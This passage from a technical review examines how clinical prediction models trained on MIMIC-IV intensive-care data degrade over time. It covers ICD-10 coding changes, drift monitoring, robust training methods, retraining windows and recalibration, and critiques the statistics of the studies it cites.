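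Agreement between the maps also doesn't show how much performance was lost, and the article's text doesn't quantify the loss. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of datasets that change over time, reports figures for a similar task, predicting death in the hospital from diagnosis and treatment codes. A model trained on patients from 2008–2013 had an AUROC of 0.909 on held-out patients from those years and 0.729 on patients from 2014–2019, though the later score had a standard deviation of 0.090 across three runs. Yao and colleagues chose datasets that showed large drops, so this loss isn't typical. They describe the inputs as ICD-9 codes, which the hospital no longer used in 2017–2019, so much of the drop may again come from coding.

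### Yearly results from three-year dates

MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year window for each admission, so any single year assigned to it is a guess. In their 2025 article, Fernández-Narro and colleagues credit their yearly dates to *Wild-Time*, but Yao and colleagues used four three-year blocks in that paper because the dates are approximate. The 2025 article gives the possible error as one year either way, but its example of an admission in 2016 labelled as 2014 is two years out.

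The yearly counts also look odd. The article reports an average of 35,781 patients a year with a standard deviation of 27,610. Twelve years at that average would total about 429,000, far more than the number of admissions, and a hospital's intake doesn't normally vary that much from year to year. In *Wild-Time*, the three-year blocks range only from 57,490 to 76,066 admissions. The dating method may have assigned too many admissions to some years and almost none to others.

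The 12 points are therefore not 12 separately observed years, and the timing of the break is unreliable. If the dates were exact, a change caused by ICD-10 should separate 2008–2015 from 2016–2019, because the hospital used the old codes for the first nine months of 2015. Neither map shows that split, and the break in recall falls at the end of 2013, on the border between two anchor-year groups and 21 months before the switch to ICD-10. Fernández-Narro and colleagues acknowledge that their dating may have made the break look sharper than it was.

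They repeated the analysis with the original three-year groups and report that their conclusions held. This supports the general finding that data and performance both differed between the early and late periods. It can't support the significance test, because a two-sided Fisher's test on four points can't give a p-value below 0.25, even for a perfect match.

The article also describes a "genuine concept shift", because the link between some code chapters and death changed. Part of this is probably relabelling. One of the chapters, "extracorporeal or systemic assistance", includes mechanical ventilation in ICD-10. If ventilated patients moved into that chapter after the switch to ICD-10, its link to death would strengthen even if they were no more likely to die than before.

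### Warning of a loss before outcomes are known

The strongest reason to monitor a model's inputs is to detect changes in how data are recorded. Five of the nine diagnosis columns in the Epic version would have gone from all zeros to many ones within weeks of October 2015. A program that counted the values in each column would have detected this without knowing which patients developed sepsis.

Monitoring of this kind has also worked outside MIMIC. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Without using patient outcomes, its monitoring system detected shifts caused by changes in demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests. Updating the model when the system raised an alarm improved predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The improvement shows that newer data helped, but it doesn't show that the alarms came at the best times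 to update.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental health service in which a model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 over about a month. A monitor that received outcomes immediately raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When outcomes arrived a month late, the same monitor raised no alarm before the simulation ended. Monitors that used only inputs and predictions gave no reliable signal either.

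The tables in *AI Gone Astray* show that the long-stay RNN got worse over the same years that the mortality RNN got better. A monitor that uses only the first 24 hours of measurements would give the same reading for both models, so it could not have predicted both changes.

A monitor that ignores outcomes also cannot detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this on lending data by changing only which borrowers defaulted. None of the measures that ignored outcomes changed at all.

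Tests for drift can also give false alarms. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compared average heart rates in MIMIC-IV between 2008–2010 and 2020–2022 and found a difference with p = 5 × 10⁻⁸. It presents this as evidence of concept drift, but heart rate is an input, so the comparison can show only covariate shift. The shift is also tiny. If each period has about 15,000 stays, the p-value corresponds to a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, or roughly one beat a minute. With enough patients, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* likewise found that detection depends heavily on sample size.

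In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to build a monitor that ignores harmless shifts. Their method, D3M, draws many plausible variants of the model's last layer and records how often the variant that differs most from the original gives a different prediction. For example, if this rate stays below 8% on 95% of batches of familiar patients, a rate of 12% on a new batch would raise an alarm. The variants should agree wherever the training data determined the prediction, so disagreement suggests patients whom the training data covered poorly.

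D3M is better targeted than a plain comparison of inputs, but it doesn't use outcomes either, so it can also miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that it detects harmful shifts relies on certain assumptions about how the data and outcomes change.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend testing separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance. This suits intensive care, where a hospital usually learns within days or weeks whether a patient survived. An input monitor can detect a broken column before then, and a check against outcomes can later show whether predictions got worse.

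### How often a newer model does better

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, measured how common harmful shifts are across 242 outcomes. Their data cover about 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The outcomes are new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and procedures within the next three months, and each outcome in each year from 2015 to 2020 counts as a separate task. A task has shifted if

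$$\text{AUROC}_t(\text{model from year } t) - \text{AUROC}_t(\text{model from year } t-1) > 0$$

where both models face the same patients from year $t$. The researchers also required the difference to be statistically significant and larger than 0.01.

Of 1,010 tasks, 98 (9.7%) had shifted, 62 of them in 2020, during the pandemic. Of the 36 earlier shifts, 32 were in laboratory outcomes, and some of those came from changes in recording, such as a new formula for kidney function. So before the pandemic, a one-year-old logistic regression was rarely much worse than a new one. The study doesn't measure how a model performs after ten years.

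Changes in inputs are a poor guide to harm. Between 2019 and 2020, 781 inputs changed significantly in frequency, but only about a quarter of the outcomes shifted, if Ji and colleagues tested all 242 in 2020. In another case, the harm came from a policy change outside the patient record. Medicare stopped paying for inpatient consultations, and the share of heart failure patients who received one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%.

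*AI Gone Astray* tracked a frozen model's score from one period to the next. Ji and colleagues also tried this method, and it flagged 72 tasks. In 35 of them, a model trained on newer data was not significantly better than the old one. The method also missed 61 of the 98 tasks where the newer model was significantly better. One of these was colonoscopy in 2020. The 2019 model's AUROC was higher that year than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did better still.

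Ji and colleagues also searched each task for a group of patients for whom the old model performed worse than the new one, and found one in 93.0% of tasks. That figure probably overstates change over time. The search can use the outcome to define the group, so it can select patients with the outcome to whom the new model gives higher risks and patients without it to whom the new model gives lower risks. The new model is then almost guaranteed to rank patients in that group better. The same search could also find a group in which one of two models trained on random halves of the same year's data performs better, because those models would differ a little too.

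## Retraining and robust training methods on MIMIC-IV

A hospital that expects its model to perform worse over time can periodically train a new one, or try to train the original so that its performance declines more slowly. Retraining requires enough recent patients with known outcomes. The second approach, often called robust training, uses only past patients, or past patients plus the records of new ones whose outcomes are still unknown. In studies from 2022 and 2023, robust training brought no consistent benefit on MIMIC-IV. Retraining generally worked better with all the past data than with recent years alone.

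### Ordinary training and two alternatives

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, picks the model with the smallest average error on the training patients. For $n$ patients with inputs $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, and a model $f_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, it solves

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is a measure of error such as log loss. Admission dates play no part. If three quarters of the patients come from 2008–2010, the model mostly fits those years.

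*Domain generalization* divides the training patients into periods and looks for a model that works in all of them, in the hope that a relation which held in every past period will also hold in the next one. One such method, GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), minimizes the error in whichever period $g$ is worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

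Suppose one model has errors of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.35 in three equally large periods, and another has an error of 0.27 in each. Ordinary training would select the first because its average error is lower, at 0.25. GroupDRO would select the second because its highest error in any period is 0.27, compared with 0.35 for the first.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a model to represent patients so that the same prediction rule works best in every training period. The model can use high lactate, for example, if it predicts death equally well throughout. If a routine swab predicts infection only until the hospital changes its testing policy, IRM should produce a model that doesn't use the swab, provided the policy changed during the training years.

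*Unsupervised domain adaptation* makes use of new patients before their outcomes are known. CORAL (correlation alignment) trains a network on old patients and adds a penalty if old and new patients look different to the network:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{old}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda\Big(\lVert \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_{\text{old}} - C_{\text{new}} \rVert_F^2\Big)$$

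Here $\mu$ and $C$ are the averages and covariances of the network's internal features in each group, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a new laboratory machine reads 10% higher than the old one, the penalty pushes the network towards features that don't reflect the difference, so what it learned from old patients still applies.

The penalty can also hide differences that matter. If the share of ICU patients with sepsis doubles one winter, the average patient should look sicker, and forcing the averages to match would make the new patients seem healthier than they are. Like a monitor that ignores outcomes, CORAL can't detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same.

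### The Wild-Time comparison

*Wild-Time*, the benchmark in which a mortality model lost much of its AUROC after 2013, compares 13 training methods, 11 of which apply to MIMIC-IV. Its second MIMIC-IV task is predicting readmission within 15 days from the same diagnosis and procedure codes. Yao and colleagues trained the models on 116,565 admissions from 2008–2013 and tested them on 124,907 later ones. They used the same type of transformer for every method and tuned each method on held-out admissions from the training years.

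The benchmark adapts CORAL, GroupDRO and IRM by dividing the training years into overlapping windows and treating each window as a period. CORAL therefore aligns patients from the training years with each other and never uses the later patients, so the benchmark tests it as a form of domain generalization.

Scores are averages of the 2014–2016 and 2017–2019 blocks over three training runs. The "worse block" column gives the lower of the two blocks.

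| Method | Idea | Death: AUROC | Death: worse block | Readmission: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Lowest average error | 0.729 | 0.658 | 61.3% |
| CORAL | Make periods look alike | 0.780 | 0.648 | 57.3% |
| GroupDRO | Lowest error in the worst period | 0.769 | 0.714 | 56.1% |
| LISA | Blend patients who share an outcome | 0.763 | 0.711 | 56.9% |
| IRM | One best rule for all periods | 0.762 | 0.706 | 56.5% |
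| Mixup | Blend any two patients and their outcomes | 0.737 | 0.668 | 58.8% |
| SWA | Average the weights from several points in training | 0.695 | 0.608 | 59.1% |
| Fine-tuning | Train on each period in turn | 0.634 | 0.525 | 62.2% |
| EWC | The same, protecting weights that mattered earlier | 0.621 | 0.504 | 66.4% |
| SI | Similar to EWC | 0.618 | 0.502 | 62.6% |
| A-GEM | The same, rechecking stored older cases | 0.618 | 0.504 | 64.0% |

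All five methods from CORAL to mixup predicted death better than ordinary training but readmission worse. The four methods that train on one period after another predicted readmission better than ordinary training but death worse. A hospital that chose any of these methods for its results on one task would therefore have done better with ordinary training on the other.

The evidence for gains in predicting death is also weak. CORAL's AUROC was 0.051 higher than ordinary training's, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.054 because ordinary training's AUROC varied so much between runs. CORAL scored below ordinary training in the worse of its two blocks, so its lead comes entirely from the other block.

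The results also depended on the choice of windows. When Yao and colleagues used non-overlapping windows, CORAL, GroupDRO and IRM scored 0.716, 0.728 and 0.731 on predicting death, about the same as ordinary training. They conclude that no method was consistently more robust than ordinary training across the benchmark, which also includes photographs, satellite images and news headlines.

According to the benchmark paper, one explanation for the results of the methods that train on each period in turn is that most were designed to stop a network from forgetting old data, whereas the benchmark tests it on future data.

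### Why past periods could not help

The switch to ICD-10 probably caused much of the drop in performance at predicting death, and it came after the training years ended in 2013. GroupDRO and IRM can favour relationships that held through earlier changes, but they can't learn what ICD-10 codes mean from records that don't contain any.

*Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports a similar break outside this benchmark, with performance declining slightly over time and then falling sharply after October 2015. The study's method aligns both the frequencies of the codes and the network's internal summaries of patients. Its AUROC for predictions over 360 days was 0.619 with both parts, and 0.606 or 0.603 when one was removed. Alignment may help a little when codes change, but each part added less than 0.02. Translating the codes addresses the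 cause more directly, although it has the limits that Grundmann and colleagues encountered with MIMIC-IV notes.

Yao and colleagues ran a control to check whether the later patients were simply harder to predict. They trained an ordinary model on admissions from all periods and tested it on the same later admissions. The AUROC for death rose from 0.729 to 0.910, but accuracy for readmission fell from 61.3% to 57.2%. They describe the control as confirming a loss in performance on every task, but the readmission result doesn't support that.

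Accuracy on readmission was 73.0% for held-out admissions from the training years, so it fell over time. But a model also trained on recent patients did no better, which suggests that the later cases were harder to predict. Accuracy also depends on how many patients are readmitted, so a change in the readmission rate could lower it even if the model ranked patients just as well.

The control for death, a model trained on all periods, may be too favourable. When a model learns from a block, the benchmark uses four fifths of that block for training, but it uses whole blocks to test models on later years. Unless the researchers removed the duplicates, about 80% of the control's test admissions were also in its training data. The true loss from using the old model could then be much smaller than 0.18.

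Yao and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance, then tried several dates for splitting past from future in each dataset and kept the split date that gave the largest drop. Both choices made the loss look large.

An earlier MIMIC-IV study by Lin Lawrence Guo and others (2022) reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of outcomes. According to Yao and colleagues, it found that models trained with domain generalization or unsupervised adaptation were less robust than ordinarily trained models at predicting outcomes including death, length of stay, sepsis and invasive ventilation. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, cite the same study as showing "little to no success" for these approaches.

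### Replaying deployment year by year

*Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, by Zhou, Chen and Lipton, examines how far back a hospital's data should go if the hospital retrains with ordinary methods. They checked the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning for health and found none that clearly split its data by time.

Their framework, EMDOT (Evaluation on Medical Datasets Over Time), replays what a hospital could have done at each date:

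1. Pick a year, such as 2014, and hide everything after it.
2. Train one model on all the data so far and another on the last four years only.
3. Train a third model on a random sample of all the data so far, cut to the size of the four-year set.
4. Test each model on held-out patients from 2014 and on all patients from each later year.
5. Move to the next year and repeat.

Nestor and colleagues had also compared training on recent data with training on the full history, but they tested each retrained model only on the following year. EMDOT shows how each model's performance changes if the hospital keeps it for longer than a year. The third model separates the effect of having more patients from the effect of how old their records are.

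For MIMIC-IV, Zhou and colleagues used the first ICU stays of 53,050 patients, of whom 3,334 (6.3%) died in the ICU. The inputs were laboratory results and bedside observations from the first 24 hours. The inputs included no ICD codes, so the switch to ICD-10 could not disrupt any input columns.

AUROC stayed fairly stable over the years. The four-year models did as well as the full-history models or slightly better on patients from the last training year, but the full-history models did better on average on patients from any later year. The models trained on the reduced history performed about as well as the four-year models, so older patients were roughly as useful for training as recent ones, and the advantage of the full history came from its size.

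Logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, had an AUROC of 0.935 in a year-agnostic split, compared with 0.931 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.898 for a small neural network. It remained the best of the three as the models aged.

The way Zhou and colleagues dated stays probably makes MIMIC-IV look more stable than it was. They gave each stay the middle year of its possible range, so a stay labelled 2012 could have taken place in 2013 and one labelled 2013 could have taken place in 2012. Some "future" test patients may therefore have arrived before some of the training patients. The researchers acknowledge that this could smooth out changes over time.

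The same labels place most stays in 2009, 2012, 2015 and 2018, so the amount of training data in the four-year window can change by almost half from one year to the next. For example, a window from 2012 to 2015 contains two of these years, but a window from 2013 to 2016 contains only 2015.

The other feature is the prediction task, which, unlike the one in Nestor and colleagues' study, leaves no gap between the last input and the outcome. For a patient who died after ten hours, the inputs can therefore be the readings at the time of death. A recorded heart rate of zero is apparently among the ten inputs with the largest weights in the logistic regression. A heart rate of zero means the same thing in 2009 and 2018, so these patients would keep the AUROC high even if predictions for other patients got worse.

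Uddin and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting deaths only among patients still in the ICU after 48 hours. Their gradient boosting model, trained on the year groups from 2008 to 2016, had an AUROC of 0.909 on the 2017–2019 group and 0.903 on the 2020–2022 group. They did not train a model on recent patients for comparison, but a large loss is unlikely given these scores.

Their neural network improved much more with better inputs than with a change in architecture. An earlier version summarized each vital sign without labelling it, so it could distinguish heart rate from oxygen saturation only by the size of the numbers. Labelling each variable and scaling it separately raised the average AUROC for 2020–2022 from 0.846 to 0.896. This doesn't show that the new version's performance declines more slowly over time, since its advantage may have been as large on patients from the training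 years.

### Sample size against recency

More years of data reduce the random error in a model's weights, but they also bring in patients from a time when those weights should have been different. A simple model of the trade-off, for a hospital that trains on its last $w$ years, is

$$E(w) = \frac{a}{w} + b\,w^2 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w^* = \left(\frac{a}{2b}\right)^{1/3}$$

The term $a/w$ is the error from having too few patients, and $b\,w^2$ is the error from using outdated data, if relations drift at a steady rate. With $a = 0.016$ and $b = 0.000125$, the best window is four years. It would be eight years if the drift term were an eighth as large, or two years if the hospital had eight times as many patients.

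MIMIC-IV seems to have slow drift and few deaths. Training used half of each year's patients, so if deaths were spread evenly over the year groups, a four-year window with one large year had only about 420 deaths for learning the weights of well over 100 variables. When drift is slow and deaths are few, the best training window can be longer than the whole record.

Zhou and colleagues found a different result in another of their sources, national COVID-19 data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. With 941,140 hospitalized patients, few inputs and a fast-changing epidemic, training on the recent window beat training on the full history at every model age. Adding patients from earlier periods gave little benefit because even the reduced sample was large enough.

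Older training data can also protect a model against future changes in what is recorded. In a US cancer registry, a set of variables describing the extent of disease was added in 1988 and dropped in 2003. Models trained only on data from the years in between depended on those variables and got much worse when they were dropped. Models whose training data went back before 1988 had also learned to predict without them, and avoided the decline. If the same applies in an ICU, discarding data from before a measurement was introduced would be risky when the hospital might later stop recording it.

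*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) gives newer evidence against training on very recent data alone. It tested models on records from Duke and from Mass General Brigham, another Boston health system. The model trained on a single recent year deteriorated fastest, losing 11.5% of its performance at Duke within two years. The paper's method, ADAPT, slowed the decline without reducing performance on current patients.

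ADAPT's weights also varied less between training years, with an average standard deviation of 0.086, compared with 0.106 for a model trained on pooled data. This result is more encouraging for robust training than *Wild-Time*'s, but it comes from different hospitals. The test at Duke also combines the effect of time with that of moving to a new hospital.

### Pretrained models of patient records

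Pretraining is another way to train on more patients without waiting for outcomes. Guo and colleagues treated each patient's record at Stanford as a sequence of days and trained a network to predict the next day's medical codes. This step needs no outcome labels, so it can include people who were never admitted. They then froze the network and used its summary of each patient as the input to a logistic regression. For comparison, they trained another logistic regression on counts of each patient's codes.

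Both were trained on patients admitted in 2009–2012 and tested on patients admitted up to 2021. Stanford shifts its dates by at most 30 days, so this temporal validation is much stricter than MIMIC-IV allows.

| Outcome | Test years | AUROC loss, pretrained | AUROC loss, counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of 7 days or more | 2013–2021 (average) | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Transfer to the ICU | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
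| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

The pretrained model ranked patients better than the count-based model for every outcome except readmission, in both the training period and the later years. For deaths in the hospital, the count-based model showed no clear decline over time, so pretraining had little decline to prevent.

The pretrained network did as well as or better than the same kind of network trained directly on each outcome on almost every measure, but its predicted risks of death and long stays were less well calibrated in 2017–2021. A hospital could correct some of this by adjusting the probabilities without retraining the network.

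Guo and colleagues suggest that the network's summary of a patient is less tied to the practices of one period than the raw codes are, but the benefit could also come from the extra patients. In a further experiment, larger pretraining sets gave better results for the transformer, but the smallest set covered only 2009–2012, while the largest, with 1.8 million patients, reached 2019. The researchers acknowledge that more recent data may explain part of the improvement. EMDOT's reduced history was designed to prevent this confusion of size with recency.

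More recent work with MIMIC-IV doesn't resolve this. Burkhart and colleagues used an effectively random split of the Boston data. They also tested their pretrained model on University of Chicago patients from March 2020 to March 2022. Most of those patients were probably treated later than the Boston patients, but any loss of performance could be due to the new hospital, the pandemic or the passage of time.

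*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) does use the real year groups. Its benchmark for language models, MR-Bench, draws 250 admissions from each of four MIMIC-IV periods to test "temporal generalization". But a language model trained on text from recent years was trained after all four periods had ended. A lower score on one period could mean that its records are harder to interpret, and would not show how the model will perform on patients admitted after its training ended.

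## Recalibration for patients admitted up to 2022

Retraining a model requires many recent patients with known outcomes. *Recalibration* requires far fewer because it adjusts only the probabilities the model produces. It suits a model that still ranks patients well but predicts too many or too few deaths. Two 2026 studies tested models on MIMIC-IV's newest patients, from the 2020–2022 year group, and found that a mortality model stayed well calibrated without any new outcomes but an alarm for cardiac patients did not.

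### Three ways to adjust a predicted risk

Let $p$ be the model's prediction for a patient and $p'$ the adjusted one. The smallest possible update adds the same constant to everyone's log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The hospital chooses $a$ so that the predicted number of deaths among its recent patients equals the actual number. It needs to know how many patients died, but not which ones.

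Suppose the outcome rate rises from 4.4% to 6.0% and nothing else changes, which is a pure label shift. Then

$$a = \log\frac{0.060}{0.940} - \log\frac{0.044}{0.956} \approx 0.327$$

and everyone's odds go up by a factor of 1.39. A predicted risk of 10% becomes about 13.4%.

*Platt scaling* adds a slope:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Recalibration uses the same regression that researchers use to measure the calibration intercept and slope, so the measured values can serve directly as the correction, but only if both come from a single fit. On MIMIC-IV patients, Pike's trajectory model had an intercept of 0.539 and a slope of 1.276, which Pike probably estimated together. Correcting with these values barely changes predictions near 10% and raises higher ones.

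| Predicted risk | After the rise from 4.4% to 6.0% | With intercept 0.539 and slope 1.276 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| 30% | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

*Isotonic regression* assumes no particular shape. It looks for the function $g$ that comes closest to the observed outcomes $y_i$ without ever decreasing:

$$\min_g \sum_i \big(y_i - g(p_i)\big)^2 \quad \text{with } g(p_i) \le g(p_j) \text{ whenever } p_i \le p_j$$

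Four equally large groups might have predicted risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% and observed death rates of 4%, 12%, 9% and 35%. The second and third death rates are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges those groups and gives both a risk of 10.5%. The first and fourth groups get 4% and 35%.

The first two methods leave the AUROC unchanged, provided the slope is positive, because they keep the patients in the same order. Isotonic regression can change it slightly because merging groups creates ties, although Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, claims that it cannot.

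### How many outcomes each method needs

The intercept-only update estimates one number. Its standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE}(a) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

For a mortality model about as accurate as Uddin and colleagues' model, this is about 0.13 with 100 deaths and 0.3 with 20. A hospital with 100 recent deaths would therefore usually notice a shift of 0.327, but one with 20 could easily miss it.

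Platt scaling also has to estimate the slope, so it needs deaths and survivors across a range of predicted risks. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group for testing a model on new patients. That is a sensible minimum for Platt scaling too, because it uses the same regression as measuring calibration.

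Isotonic regression needs the most data, because each step in the curve depends only on patients with nearby scores. If the patient with the highest score happened to die, the method would give a risk of 100% to anyone who later scored as high. Even with Boulanger's 435,307 test predictions, isotonic regression overestimated risk in the highest group, giving an average of 94% when the outcome occurred 81% of the time.

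Those predictions came from only 5,049 patients, because the model made a new one every five minutes. Predictions for the same patient share one illness and one outcome, so they carry much less information than the same number of predictions for different patients. When Boulanger resampled whole patients instead of single predictions, the confidence intervals for the AUROC became almost four times as wide. A hospital planning an update should measure its sample size by the number of patients with the outcome, not the number of predictions.

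Refitting the whole model takes more data than any of these methods. According to *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, a model refitted only on a small new sample can overfit because it uses none of the old data.

### Deaths in 2017–2019 and 2020–2022

Uddin and colleagues trained their models on 14,172 stays from the 2008–2016 year groups. They kept another 3,037 stays from those years for model selection and recalibration, and 3,038 for an internal test. The AUROCs below are for predicting death in the hospital. They include results for two long-established severity scores, SAPS II and SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which use only data from the first 24 hours.

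| Model | 2008–2016 (internal test) | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Logistic regression | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.887 |
| SAPS II | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.750 |
| SOFA | 0.653 | 0.729 | 0.737 |

Every model and severity score in the table does better on later patients. SAPS II dates from 1993 and SOFA from 1996, and neither was fitted to this hospital's data, so the later patients were probably easier to rank by risk. Some of the rise may also be chance, because the internal test set has only 399 deaths. Either way, the network's better results after 2016 don't rule out a slight decline in its ability to rank comparable patients.

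The network's raw probabilities were much too high in every period because of how it was trained, not because of drift. During training, Uddin and colleagues sampled deaths and survivors in roughly equal numbers, although only 13.1% of the patients died. This *class-balanced* training helps a network learn from a rare outcome, but it inflates the predicted odds by a factor of about 0.869/0.131, or 6.6. A patient with a true risk of 5% would get a prediction of about 26%.

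The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed rates across groups of patients sorted by predicted risk. The raw ECE was between 0.17 and 0.19 on all three MIMIC-IV test sets, including the one from the training years. A researcher who had tested the network only on patients from 2020–2022 could have wrongly concluded that its calibration had worsened over a decade.

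Uddin and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, fitted only on the 3,037 validation stays from 2008–2016. The ECE fell to between 0.010 and 0.015. With groups of 300 to 600 patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.01 by chance, so there was little miscalibration left to correct. The calibration slopes were between 0.90 and 0.98, and the intercepts, estimated with the slope fixed at 1, were within 0.05 of zero.

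So the predictions for 2020–2022 were about right, even though the death rate had risen to 15.1% and no outcomes from after 2016 were used. If only the death rate had changed, the intercept for that group would have been about 0.17. It was at most 0.05, so most of the rise was reflected in the patients' readings (covariate shift), and the network's predictions rose to match. The year group overlaps the pandemic, but the study has no information on which patients had COVID-19.

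The same correction was not enough at other hospitals. In eICU, a database from hospitals across the United States, the network's calibration slope was 0.72. When the network predicted that one patient's odds of death were 10 times another's, the actual ratio was about 5 ($10^{0.72} \approx 5.2$). In MIMIC-IV, the actual ratio for the same prediction was between 8 and 9.5.

Gradient boosting had a slope of 0.84 in eICU after the same kind of recalibration, but its predicted odds were about 1.5 times too high overall. The model hadn't needed recalibration, and recalibrating it on the wrong patients slightly worsened its Brier score there, from 0.086 to 0.088.

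Missing data may explain some of the network's problems. Staff recorded a Glasgow coma score in the first 48 hours for 99% of the MIMIC-IV stays but only 65% of the eICU stays. An average of five networks had an AUROC of 0.852 for eICU patients with a coma score and 0.775 for those without, although the two groups also differ in other ways. Platt scaling can make predicted risks less extreme, but it can't supply the missing score. Predictions from Boston models don't always become too extreme elsewhere. Pike's models, which never used the coma score, had calibration slopes slightly above 1 in eICU.

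Some uses of a model don't depend on calibration. If a hospital flags the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, only the ranking matters. In MIMIC-IV, this group included 44% to 50% of the deaths.

### A cardiac alarm with and without new outcomes

Boulanger compared a fully frozen system with one that had learned from outcomes in the new period. The system combines data from monitors, laboratories and charts to warn of deterioration in cardiac ICUs. Every five minutes it estimates the patient's risk over the next 12 hours of starting drugs to support the circulation, going on a ventilator or dying in the ICU.

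Boulanger trained gradient-boosted trees, an LSTM and a transformer on patients from 2008–2019 and tested them on patients from 2020–2022. Each model makes a prediction from 86 inputs. A logistic regression combines the three predictions, and isotonic regression adjusts the result. The outcome occurred after 4.4% of predictions in the earlier period and 6.0% in the later one.

In the frozen version, Boulanger fitted every stage on data from the earlier years. In the other version, Boulanger kept the three models frozen but refitted the combining step and the isotonic regression on outcomes from 2020–2022, and scored each patient with a fit that excluded that patient's data.

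| Version, tested on 2020–2022 | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | 0.817 | 0.019 | 0.0512 |
| Last two stages refitted on 2020–2022 | 0.815 | 0.000 | 0.0494 |
| Frozen logistic regression on the same inputs | 0.756 | 0.010 | 0.0515 |

The difference in AUROC is noise, since the refitted system's AUROC varied by 0.005 when Boulanger repeated the whole training four times. But the difference in calibration is real and large enough to matter. By Brier score, the frozen system did hardly better than a logistic regression that ranked patients far worse.

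The refit goes a little beyond recalibration, because it can also change the weight given to each of the three models. But since the ranking didn't improve, the benefit must have come from better probabilities.

A simpler update, changing only the intercept, might have achieved most of the improvement. The ECE can never be smaller than the gap between the average predicted risk and the actual outcome rate. If the frozen system still predicted 4.4% on average, that gap accounts for 0.016 of the 0.019, and an intercept-only update would close it. Boulanger didn't try one, and doesn't report a calibration intercept or slope that would show which way the frozen risks were wrong.

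The correction of 0.327 from the first worked example may be too large here, though. An ECE of 0.010 means that the frozen logistic regression predicted an average risk of at least 5.0%, so some of the rise was visible in the inputs, as it was for Uddin and colleagues' patients, but the rest was not. The two studies' results may also differ because staff decide when to start a drug or a ventilator, and their criteria can change while patients' readings stay the same.

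Small errors in probability matter when an alarm has a fixed threshold. Boulanger gives an example in which missing a deterioration is five times as harmful as a false alarm. The best threshold for a calibrated model is then a risk of one in six, or about 17%. If the real odds are 1.39 times the predicted odds, an alarm with this threshold does not sound until the real risk reaches about 22%.

To account for class imbalance, Boulanger gave each prediction that preceded a deterioration about 22 times the weight of the others when training the LSTM and the transformer. Like class-balanced sampling, this weighting inflates the predicted odds, raising the prediction for an average patient from 4.4% to about 50%.

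Boulanger tried to correct the two networks with *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds by a single number. This leaves a 50% risk unchanged because its log-odds are zero, so the inflated predictions stayed where they were. In the main test, which does not separate the periods, the ECE was 0.334 for the LSTM and 0.372 for the transformer. For patients from 2020–2022 it was lower, at 0.281 and 0.294, probably because the outcome rate had risen a little towards the inflated predictions rather than because the networks had improved. The later stages of the system remove the inflation, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the frozen and refitted versions.

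Recalibration also can't correct for an input whose meaning changes. Two of the 86 inputs describe a patient's medications, but they were zero throughout training because the data had no prescription records. A live hospital feed would fill them, much as the switch to ICD-10 filled empty columns in *AI Gone Astray*. Boulanger's software therefore holds both at zero until someone retrains the models with prescription records.

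Another 29 inputs, including the two medication inputs, record only how staff documented and managed the patient, such as whether a lactate result was missing. These 29 alone gave an AUROC of 0.767, yet removing them lowered the full system's AUROC by only 0.007. Boulanger prefers the version without them for a future trial. That version would also be less affected by changes in charting habits, although the study didn't test it by period.

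### Older evidence from veterans' hospitals and heart surgery

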